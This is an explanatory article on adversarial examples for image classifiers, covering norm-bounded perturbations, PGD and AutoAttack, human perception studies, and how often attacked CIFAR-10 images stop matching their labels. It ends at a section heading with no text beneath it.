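# When small perturbations change meaning: perceptible epsilon-ball adversarial examples and invariance adversarial examples

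## What does an epsilon-ball adversarial example take for granted?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In what became the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted the colour values of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. The photograph looked the same to people, but GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, gave it a different label.

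*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the large literature on defences that followed. It found that nearly every paper used the same rule, under which the attacker starts from an ordinary input and may move it by at most a fixed distance, ε (epsilon). The inputs within that distance form a norm ball, or epsilon-ball, and all of them count as having the original label. The rule is convenient because a computer can check distance far more easily than meaning, but it assumes that nothing inside the ball has become a picture of something else. Where that assumption fails, a model that gives one answer throughout the ball must get some inputs wrong. Researchers call the inputs it gets wrong in this way invariance adversarial examples.

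### Images, perturbations and norms

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. The image is represented as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one per pixel for greyscale and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for colour. A neural network uses these numbers to compute a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Three datasets recur in this research. MNIST contains 28 by 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, so each image is 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, so each image is 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

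A perturbation δ is a second list of numbers, which the attacker adds to the image x to obtain x + δ. A norm measures its size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three norms in wide use:

- ℓ0 counts the pixels that changed.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value.

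Take a greyscale image of four pixels and the perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). Two pixels changed, so its ℓ0 size is 2. Its ℓ2 size is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and its ℓ∞ size is 0.4. On a full MNIST digit the three norms can rank the same changes quite differently:

| Change to a 784-pixel digit | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 pixels go from black to white | 25 | 5 | 1 |
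| Every pixel moves by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 forbids flipping even one pixel and allows a faint change everywhere. An ℓ0 limit of 25 does the reverse.

Carlini and Wagner caution that no distance metric perfectly matches human judgments of similarity. Gilmer and colleagues call these norms a poor proxy for what people see. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a viewer but a large one in any of these norms. Pictures at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can also range from nearly identical to badly spoiled, because the norm measures how much the pixel values changed but not the pattern of the changes.

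### Robust error, and how researchers measure it

The quantity that most defences try to reduce is the robust error. In the notation of Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, lightly adapted, it is

R_ε(f) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{ f(x + δ) ≠ y } ]

Robust accuracy is the fraction of images x in the data that the classifier f still assigns their given label y after an attacker adds the worst perturbation δ in the epsilon-ball. This definition keeps y fixed as δ varies and has no term for the true label of x + δ.

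Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed adversarial training as two opposing optimisations. The inner one searches the ball for the perturbation that maximises the model's loss (a smooth measure of how wrong its prediction is), and the outer one adjusts the model to make that worst loss small. In practice, the trainer replaces each training image with its perturbed version and keeps the old label. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described the method as replacing a human labeller with "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

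The usual way to do the inner search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, moves every value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, and repeats. For an ℓ∞ ball and step size α, one round is

δ ← clip to [−ε, ε] of ( δ + α · sign(∇L) )

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Against a 20-step PGD attack, the CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues had trained this way fell from 87.3% accuracy on clean images to 45.8%. Their MNIST model held up much better, going from 98.8% to 89.3% under 100 steps and 20 restarts.

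A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, since a better search might have succeeded, so attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, note that the standing advice is to run PGD for 1,000 steps or more per image, and that on a robust image the search often cycles between the same few points. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to PGD's fixed step size and to its usual loss, whose gradient can vanish when a model is very confident. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, and one uses only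 the model's outputs and no gradients. They tested it on more than 50 published models, and it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop exceeded 10%.

Certified robustness gives a lower bound on the same number. A certificate is a mathematical proof that a model's prediction is constant throughout a norm ball. For example, Tramèr and colleagues examine an MNIST model with certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4. This means that for 87% of the test images, a proof guarantees that the model assigns the test label to every input within that distance. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, prefer proofs to attacks where proofs are feasible, but point out that such a proof covers only the specific images it starts from. The proof also covers only the model's output, and whether that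 output is correct everywhere in the ball depends on the ball's size.

### Where the customary bounds came from

For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ℓ∞ bound of 0.25. They argued in a footnote that each pixel records roughly "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should be able to handle changes of that size, and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. Mądry and colleagues later trained and tested at 0.3, which became the usual bound for MNIST.

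The CIFAR-10 bound comes from the same paper by Mądry and colleagues. They allowed a change of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale of image files, which is 8/255 or about 0.031. They said they wanted a set of perturbations that captures perceptual similarity. They called the ℓ∞ ball a natural choice, noted that earlier work had studied it, and left richer notions of similarity to future research.

Goodfellow and colleagues also argued for small bounds from the precision of image files. An 8-bit file discards differences finer than 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to react to them. This reasoning is sound for differences that small, but it does not cover a bound of 8/255, which is eight times the file's precision.

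The customary bound on ImageNet is 4/255, which is also the one used in RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) took their bounds from earlier literature, on the understanding that "the true label should stay the same" for ordinary inputs. That describes what the bounds are intended to do, which is different from showing people the perturbed images and asking what they see.

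These epsilon values are still in use. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the leaderboard's models, 98 from the CIFAR-10 track at 8/255 and 30 from the ImageNet track at 4/255. The most robust of the CIFAR-10 models has an accuracy of 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack.

### What 8/255 permits

A 3% change to a single value is negligible, but the ℓ∞ norm doesn't limit how many values change, so all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can change by the full 8/255 at once. The ℓ2 distance can then reach √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. RobustBench's ℓ2 track for CIFAR-10 has a bound of 0.5, so the corners of the ℓ∞ ball are more than three times as far from the original image as that track allows. For an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255 permits an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1.

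The attacker also chooses the direction of every change. Raising one patch of the picture by 8 levels and lowering the patch next to it by 8 changes the difference between them by 16 levels. That is enough to draw a faint shape on a plain background, or to erase any detail that stood out from its surroundings by 16 levels or less. Random noise of the same size would almost never do either, but gradient-based attacks do not choose directions at random, and neither would an attacker who wanted to alter the picture's content.

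### Three claims that travel together

Deciding whether a changed picture still deserves its label requires a source of true labels that is independent of the model, called the oracle. Tramèr and colleagues define it as a function that gives every possible input its true label, or assigns it to a "garbage class" if it shows nothing that can be labelled. In practice, the oracle is the agreed judgment of human labellers. Ideally, a classifier would match it on every input that has a label. People can't check each of the millions of perturbed images that arise in training, so researchers use the norm ball instead and assume that any image inside it keeps the original's label.

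Discussions of the norm ball often run three claims together:

- People cannot see the change.
- The true label is unchanged.
- The classifier should therefore give the same answer.

If people truly cannot tell two pictures apart, they will give both the same label, but they may also give the same label to pictures that look different. Gilmer and colleagues therefore separate "indistinguishable" perturbations from "content-preserving" ones. Their example of the latter is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops or reframes the video to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers can see the alteration but still recognize the same match. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a realistic attack that required an indistinguishable change and did not find a compelling one. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) defines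 a changed input as adversarial if the oracle's label stays the same and the model's answer becomes wrong, however large or obvious the change.

Requiring the same answer throughout the ball assumes only that the true label doesn't change, but this must hold at every point in the ball. Carlini and colleagues state that the usual definition assumes small changes under the chosen metric leave the true class unchanged. A perturbed picture can break this assumption by showing another class or by no longer showing anything recognisable. In the second case no answer is right, but the robust-error formula still counts every answer except y as an error.

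### The uniform grey image

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the assumption fails for every image once the ℓ∞ bound reaches 0.5. No pixel value is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey, so the attacker can turn any image into the same flat grey picture. The classifier must give that picture a single label, which is correct for at most a tenth of the originals in a test set with ten equally common classes. No architecture or training method can therefore raise robust accuracy above 10%. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, whose reported accuracy of 70% at a bound of 0.7 could only reflect a weak attack.

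When the bound is just below 0.5, perfect robustness can be possible even though people would struggle to read the perturbed images. Suppose a digit is purely black and white and the bound is 0.49. The attacker can raise black to 0.49 and lower white to 0.51, a difference of about five grey levels out of 255. A program that rounds every pixel to the nearer of 0 and 1 recovers the original digit perfectly, so perfect robustness is possible on such images, but a person would see something very close to a blank grey square. The ink argument for MNIST has the same limitation, since it shows that the information survives but not that a person can still read the digit. At a bound of 0.3, the attacker can leave strokes at 0.7 on a background of 0.3, which is still decent contrast, but could instead use the perturbation to add strokes that weren't in the original.

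A smaller perturbation can turn a photograph flat grey, because most of its values are not at the extremes. If all the values in a picture lie between 0.3 and 0.7, a bound of 0.2 is enough to turn every value into 0.5. This fits the rule of thumb in Carlini and colleagues' guide that noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognisable, while people can often still read an MNIST digit at 0.3. The customary CIFAR-10 bound of 0.031 is well under 0.2, but only experiments with human viewers can show how many pictures change meaning within that bound.

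## Do perturbations within the usual bounds change what people see?

At the usual bounds, people can often see that something is wrong with an image. There is much less evidence that they see it as an image of something else, and the experiments that found large changes in what people see allowed perturbations several times larger than the benchmarks do. Some researchers ask people whether an image looks altered or whether two images differ, while others ask what the image shows. Only answers to the last question bear directly on the image's label.

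The results also depend on how long people look, how large the picture is, and which model the attacker used to compute the perturbation. The choice of model matters a great deal.

### Do people notice the perturbation?

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, proposed a form of adversarial training that leaves the important parts of each image unperturbed. They also tested whether 330 people, recruited through the online platform Prolific, could notice perturbations. Each person first saw an ordinary photograph next to one perturbed at an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, and then an example at 1/255, as a warning that some perturbations would be hard to spot. The person then judged whether each of 50 images was perturbed. The images were ten bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, each shown unperturbed and at bounds of 1/255,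 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

People almost always missed the weakest perturbations. They identified most of the perturbed images at 4/255 and above, and their success rate exceeded 80% at 8/255.

These conditions favour detection. The participants knew what they were looking for, they saw each bird several times, and four in five of the images were perturbed. But they can't simply have answered "perturbed" every time, because they would then have caught every perturbation, including those at 1/255.

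Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, found much lower rates with a quicker task. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same or different. One image was a photograph from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the other was a perturbed version of it, computed against a model adversarially trained for that type of attack. Participants called the pair different 7% of the time at 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. They also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so the perturbation at 4/255 added only about seven percentage points.

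The gap between 39% and over 80% at the same bound probably comes mostly from the difference in tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues' participants had only one second to search a photograph for faint texture, and they had to compare it with another picture from memory. The safest conclusion seems to be that people can usually find an 8/255 perturbation if they know to look for it, but will often miss it if they have only a moment. At 4/255, the customary ImageNet bound, people notice the perturbation anywhere from rarely to more than half the time, depending on the task. Neither study used pictures as small as those in CIFAR-10, where 8/255 is the customary bound.

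### No pixel norm marks the point of noticing

A bound on a norm would be a good stand-in for visibility if people began to notice perturbations at roughly the same distance every time. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested this for a whole family of norms at once. The p-norm of a perturbation raises the size of each change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root:

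‖δ‖ₚ = ( Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ )^(1/p)

ℓ2 is the case p = 2, and ℓ∞ is what the formula approaches as p grows without limit.

Their participants started with an unaltered photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation one step at a time until the picture looked just noticeably different. Each photograph came with ten perturbations. Two were from standard attacks, and the other eight were artificial, such as a rectangle in the middle or scattered dots. Of 68 participants, 42 passed all the attention checks.

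If a perturbation changes s pixel values by the same amount a, its p-norm is a·s^(1/p). If a p-norm determined when people notice a perturbation, two perturbations that change the same number of values would become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is. Sen and colleagues made artificial perturbations that changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, either at random places or around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered changes at 62 levels out of 255 and the changes around the eyes at 37, a difference that no choice of p can explain.

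The ℓ∞ norm also ignores how much of the picture changes. In the cat photograph, the median participant noticed an 8-by-12-pixel rectangle when its values changed by 35 levels, and a 101-by-101-pixel square when its values changed by 12. In the panda photograph, a large square became noticeable at 6 levels, while a shift of every value in the picture towards mid-grey became noticeable at 9.5. At an ℓ∞ bound of 8 levels, most people would therefore notice the square and most would miss the shift, although the shift changes more pixels. Sen and colleagues suspect that the black-and-white panda made the edges of the square stand out.

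The 3-norm came closest to the participants' judgments, but it still varied a lot from one perturbation to another. Three photographs are also a small sample, and people don't normally look at a picture by switching back and forth between versions of it.

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, used more images and fewer people. They applied six standard attacks at five strengths each to 12 ImageNet photographs, which gave 360 perturbed images. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 viewers compared each one with its original, side by side, and rated the damage on a five-point scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". Fezza and colleagues then checked how well various distance measures predicted the average ratings:

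| Measure | Correlation with viewers' ratings |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.52 |
| ℓ0 | 0.89 |
| ℓ2 | 0.91 |
| Most Apparent Distortion, the best of 15 image-quality measures | 0.98 |

ℓ∞ did worst of all 18 measures, and it is the norm behind the customary bounds on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The respectable score for ℓ2 looks at first like a disagreement with Sen and colleagues, who rejected every norm. The difference probably lies in the perturbations. All of Fezza and colleagues' images came from gradient-based attacks, which tend to produce similar-looking texture, so the total amount of change predicts visibility fairly well. Sen and colleagues included boxes and dots, for which the location and shape of the change matter too.

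Measures built from neural networks may do better. Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS, which passes both images through a network and compares their activations layer by layer. Across the seven types of attack they studied, the average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people called the images different. Sen and colleagues had also tried a distance taken from a neural network and found that it failed, but they used only the network's last hidden layer. Their test was also harder, because it required every just-noticeable image to lie at the same distance, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues looked only for a good correlation.

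Attacks without a norm bound can also be visible. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) examined six attacks that have no limit on pixel distance and instead try to make changes that look natural. Three alter colours, and three use diffusion models, the systems behind many image generators. The study collected over 34,000 ratings, and its 346 participants judged how modified the images looked. None of the six attacks produced imperceptible images by the study's standard.

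### Is a visible perturbation a defect?

Redgrave and Czajka conclude that perturbations of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks, and that robustness at small bounds deserves more attention. Their reasoning applies to systems where a human operator sees the inputs and can step in.

In many systems, nobody inspects the input. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case of an attack that had to be invisible, and they give several examples of attackers who can make obvious changes. Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone can show the camera anything, because nobody else is watching. A spammer has to keep the message readable, but it doesn't have to resemble any earlier message. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Even when a person does inspect the input, they usually have no original to compare it with.

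Visible noise alone is therefore no reason to discard a test image, as long as people would still give the image its original label. The formal definition that Fazlija and colleagues propose for attacks without a norm bound has separate conditions for label and visibility. People must still give the image its original label, and they must also rate it as hardly more modified than ordinary images.

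A norm can also be a good guide to one of the two properties and a poor guide to the other. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for MNIST digits of different classes that lie close together, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair by ℓ0 was a 3 and a 7 that differ in 63 of 784 pixels. One 7 and one 9 were 3.21 apart in ℓ2, whereas moving every pixel by 0.3, the usual ℓ∞ bound on MNIST, gives an ℓ2 distance of 8.4. A digit can be closer to one of another class than to a noisy copy of itself under any of ℓ0, ℓ1 (the sum of all the changes) and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ distance between the digits in these pairs was close to the maximum of 1, so ℓ∞ was the better guide in this comparison to which images share a label, even though it was the worst at predicting what viewers notice.

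That supports ℓ∞, but it only covers pairs of digits in the dataset. An attacker can construct new images much closer to the original.

### Perturbations designed to change the class

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tried to construct such perturbations. They made two altered versions of each image they took from MNIST and CIFAR-10. One came from an ordinary attack meant to mislead only the model. The other stayed within a similar distance of the original but was meant to mislead people as well. They attacked the two adversarially trained models from Mądry and colleagues' paper.

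Each of the 399 participants saw only one type of image (unaltered, altered by the ordinary attack, or meant to mislead people), so nobody could compare versions. They chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The whole session took about six minutes on average, long enough to consider each image.

For the ℓ0 study on MNIST, one team member edited 75 digits by hand in a photo editor while watching the model's output, trying to change as few pixels as possible. On CIFAR-10, Sharif and colleagues combined a gradient-based attack with SSIM, which measures similarity by comparing brightness, contrast and local structure. They steered the ordinary attack towards high SSIM, so the result would look like the original, and the other version towards low SSIM. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

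| Norm and dataset | Distance | Unaltered images | Ordinary attack | Images meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The clearest result is on MNIST, where changing about 35 pixels was enough to make people read a different digit. An ordinary attack that changed slightly more pixels had no measurable effect on them. Participants were also nearly as confident about the edited digits (4.19 on average) as about the unaltered ones (4.47), so most of them saw a clear digit from another class rather than guessing at a spoiled image.

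The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. Average confidence was above 4.3 on unaltered images in both studies, but fell to 2.97 on altered images in the ℓ2 study and 3.04 in the ℓ∞ study. This drop suggests that many of the altered images had become hard to recognise rather than convincing pictures of something else, though either outcome makes the original label doubtful.

The distances are also well above those in today's benchmarks. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 is about 25/255, roughly three times the customary 8/255, and an ℓ2 distance of 6 is twelve times the bound of 0.5 used on the public leaderboard. Sharif and colleagues took the ℓ∞ distance from earlier work and chose the ℓ2 distance themselves after finding no accepted limit. They acknowledge that fooling people might be impossible at smaller thresholds. Their study shows that a norm bound does not by itself guarantee that an image's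 label stays correct, and that two images at the same distance can differ greatly in how readable they are. It does not establish whether 8/255 is small enough to preserve the label.

### Brief glimpses and small biases

Two other experiments tested for weaker effects on people's judgments. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) flashed photographs for roughly 60 to 70 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast patterns that cut off further visual processing. Participants then chose quickly between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32/255, and came from an attack on ten image models at once, with an added stage that imitated early processing in the human eye. People made more mistakes on these images than on controls in which the same perturbation was upside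 down. The controls had the same amount of noise, so the pattern of the perturbation must have mattered.

The bound here was eight times the customary one for ImageNet, and Sharif and colleagues noted at the time that it was higher than was common in practice. The very short viewing time also matters, because a wrong first impression doesn't mean the label has changed. The label depends on what people see when they can look properly.

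Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller perturbations, from 2/255 to 16/255. They showed people two perturbed versions of the same photograph. For example, one version was perturbed to push a model towards "cat" and the other towards a different class. They then asked which version looked more like a cat, even if the photograph didn't show one. People picked the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even at 2/255.

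This is the only one of these class experiments with bounds at or below the usual ones. A forced choice between two nearly identical pictures can detect a very slight preference. Someone who finds one picture of a vase slightly more cat-like than the other will still call both vases. The experiment shows that people are at least somewhat sensitive to these perturbations, but it gives no reason to change any labels.

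### Why robust models produce recognisable perturbations

A gradient-based attack changes the input in ways the model is sensitive to, so the perturbation shows what the model relies on. An ordinary model relies on anything that helped it predict labels in training, including patterns too faint or scattered for people to use. An attack on such a model can succeed by slightly changing many of these patterns, and the result looks like noise to a person.

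*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple model of what adversarial training does to such patterns. Suppose the label y is either +1 or −1. The input contains one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also contains d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

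With p = 95%, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has the same mean, 0.03y, but a standard deviation of only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. A model trained in the ordinary way will learn to use the weak features because together they predict the label better than the strong one.

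An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move each weak feature against the label, shifting the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y. The classifier's accuracy then falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. The strong feature is hardly affected, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1. Adversarial training therefore teaches the model to ignore the weak features and use the strong one. This lowers accuracy on clean data from 99.9% to 95%, but the model keeps nearly all of that accuracy under attack.

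In a photograph, the strong features would include the outline of an animal or the texture of its coat. Once a model has learned to ignore faint patterns, an attacker has to change these larger structures to alter its answer, and people use many of the same structures. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of ordinary models look like speckle, while those of adversarially trained models follow the edges and outlines of the object. Redgrave and Czajka applied this observation by using an adversarially trained model to automatically map the important regions in an image.

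Tsipras and colleagues also attacked robust models with budgets well beyond those used in training, and the resulting images showed recognisable features of the new class. They then blended each of these images with its original in varying proportions. The blends changed smoothly from one class to the other, with plausible-looking images in between. They resembled results from neural networks trained to generate images, although the robust models were trained only to classify.

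If a norm ball centered on the original image contains the last image in one of these interpolations, it also contains every image between them. If the last image really shows another class, the ball includes images with at least two different true labels. Experiments are needed to determine how far the interpolation must go before people change their answer.

### How far a robust model can move people

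Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran such an experiment. They used ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, grouped into nine familiar animal classes such as dog, bird and crab. They generated the perturbations with four versions of the same network, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at ℓ2 bounds of 1, 3 and 10. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then a blank grey screen, and picked one of the nine classes with no time limit. The researchers tested 119 people and corrected the results for careless answers.

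At an ℓ2 distance of 30, perturbations generated with the ordinary network had very little effect. Perturbations of the same size generated with the network trained at a bound of 3 led people to choose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. The images, task and viewing time were the same, so the difference comes from the model used to generate the perturbations. Tests with viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds gave largely similar results, so the effect probably doesn't depend on brief viewing.

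A disruption rate of 90% can include images that did not clearly show another class, because participants had no option for "none of these" and had to name an animal even if they saw an unrecognisable blur. In a second experiment, which partly addresses this problem, Gaziv and colleagues chose a target class in advance and perturbed each image towards it. People then picked that exact class about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Mixing in part of a real photograph of the target class, at the same distance, had no noticeable effect, so the robust model's perturbations were evidently a far more efficient way to suggest that class.

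However, people can pick the target class without finding the image convincing, since with only nine options a hint of fur or a shell may be enough. When the starting image was random noise, people picked the target about 70% of the time, although the images for some classes often looked unconvincing.

The perturbations were large by benchmark standards, as in Sharif and colleagues' study. A distance of 30 is about five times the 6.1 that the customary ImageNet bound allows. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, would change every pixel value by about 20 levels out of 255. Gaziv and colleagues nonetheless call this budget small, because they estimate that people still recognise objects reliably under random noise of that size and because typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart.

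Weaker effects began much closer to the usual range. The chance that people would choose the target class passed 10% at an ℓ2 distance of 9 with the network trained at a bound of 3, 11 with the network trained at 10, and 47 with blended photographs. A distance of 9 is a little more than the 4/255 bound permits, but less than the 12.2 that an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 would allow on images of this size. The comparison is rough, because an ℓ2 attack can concentrate its changes in a few places and an ℓ∞ attack can't.

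The network trained at a bound of 1 was much less effective at changing people's answers, and the one trained at 10 was slightly less efficient than the one trained at 3. More adversarial training therefore did not always bring the model closer to human vision. Perturbations also had to be roughly twice as large to change people's answers as often as they changed the answers of a second copy of the robust network. Robust models seem to use some of the same features as people, but they are still easier to fool.

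Researchers benchmark a defended model by attacking it, and the better the defence, the more likely the attack is to add or remove something that people recognise. Evidence from ordinary models, where perturbations mostly don't change what people see, is therefore a poor guide to attacks on robust ones. On CIFAR-10, the most important images to check are those that the strongest models still misclassify at 8/255, and researchers have since asked people to label them.

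## How much measured failure comes from images that no longer match their label?

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best model, one of the strongest on CIFAR-10, at the customary bound of 8/255 and had people label every image the model got wrong. They found that 28% of those images no longer showed a recognisable instance of their original class. This figure is rough, because only three people did the labelling and some of the images were hard to recognise even before the attack.

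### Scaling laws that level off near 90%

Ordinary models classify nearly 100% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but the best robust accuracy at the time of the study was 71%. Bartoldson and colleagues originally wanted to know whether larger models and more data would close this gap.

They adversarially trained WideResNets, a standard family of image networks, in eight sizes from 6 million to 316 million parameters. The training images came from image generators of varying quality, in sets of 5 million to 100 million. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and the number of training images D. For generated images that match real ones perfectly, the law is

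L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

The first two terms shrink slowly as the model and the dataset grow. Halving the second term takes about 20 times as many images. The last term, 0.48, stays constant.

A straight line fitted to the trained models' results converts loss, L, into accuracy: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. With 316 million parameters and 100 million perfect images, the predicted loss is 0.68 and the predicted accuracy is about 74%. With unlimited parameters and images, the predictions are 0.48 and 90%.

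Getting close to that limit would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, which they estimate would keep 25,000 high-end graphics processors busy for 3,000 years. Their best model took a little over 10^21 operations. It has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million samples. It scored 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, the latter nearly three points above the previous record.

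The 90% figure is a long extrapolation, since no model in the study got past the mid-70s. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a second formula with a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which corresponds to 87% on the same straight line. The accuracies used to fit that line come from a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to give results about one point higher than AutoAttack. A limit in the high 80s would fit their evidence about as well. The floor describes only one training method applied to one family of networks, and we can't tell from the formula why the last errors remain.

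### Labelling the model's mistakes

One possible explanation is that some attacked images no longer match their label. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 each assigned every attacked image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people worked in batches of 100 over several days, with no time limit, and also labelled the clean version of each image after the attacked one.

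Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one of the three human labellers gave it with high confidence. They called all other images invalid, including those where a single labeller gave the original label without high confidence, since that could have been a lucky guess. This left 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones.

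They divided the invalid images into two kinds. On deceptive images, most of the people and the model agreed on the same wrong class. In the published examples, the attack had added features of birds, deer or dogs that the clean pictures don't have. The other invalid images are ambiguous, which means they show no clear object. Deceptive images made up 39% of the invalid ones, so the 10,000 test images divide roughly as follows:

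| Result under attack | Images |
|---|---|
| Model gives the original label | 7,371 |
| Model is wrong, image is valid | 1,902 |
| Model is wrong, image is ambiguous | about 443 |
| Model is wrong, image is deceptive | about 284 |

The deceptive images are the most problematic for the benchmark because it scores them by their original label. If an attack makes a horse look like a dog, and people and the model both answer "dog", the benchmark records a failure. A model that still answered "horse" would get credit, even though the image would be an invariance adversarial example for that model.

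Removing all 727 invalid images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49%, a large correction for this benchmark. But most of the model's measured errors, 1,902 of 2,629, are on images that still pass as examples of their class.

The validity rule can accept images with doubtful labels and reject images that the attack did not make worse. If an image looks equally like a dog and a horse, and each of the four labellers picks one of the two at random, at least two will choose the original label 11 times out of 16, and the image will count as valid. Random guessing among all ten classes would produce at least two correct answers only about 5% of the time. The rule also ignores the clean version, so a picture that nobody could identify before the attack counts as invalid even if the attack did it no further harm.

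### Where the human score of 90.46% comes from

Bartoldson and colleagues also report that people would get 90.46% of the attacked images right. The people never saw most of those images. The figure assumes that they would correctly label all 7,371 images that the model got right, and adds the average number they got right among the other 2,629:

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

The average person therefore labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 images correctly, or 64%. GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly, which gives it a total of 85.31% by the same method.

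The assumption about the other 7,371 images is generous. Sharif and colleagues' participants gave the expected label to only 91% to 93% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The 7,371 images are probably easier than average, because the model classified them correctly even under attack. But if people missed 3% of them, the human score would fall to about 88%.

The reported human score rises to 96.46% when the invalid images are removed, which implies about 1,574 correct answers on the 1,902 valid images, or 83%. That leaves about 101 correct answers on the 727 invalid images, or 14%, not far above the 10% expected from random guessing. This share is low partly because the rule for calling an image invalid selects images that most labellers got wrong.

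### How much of the human error did the attack cause?

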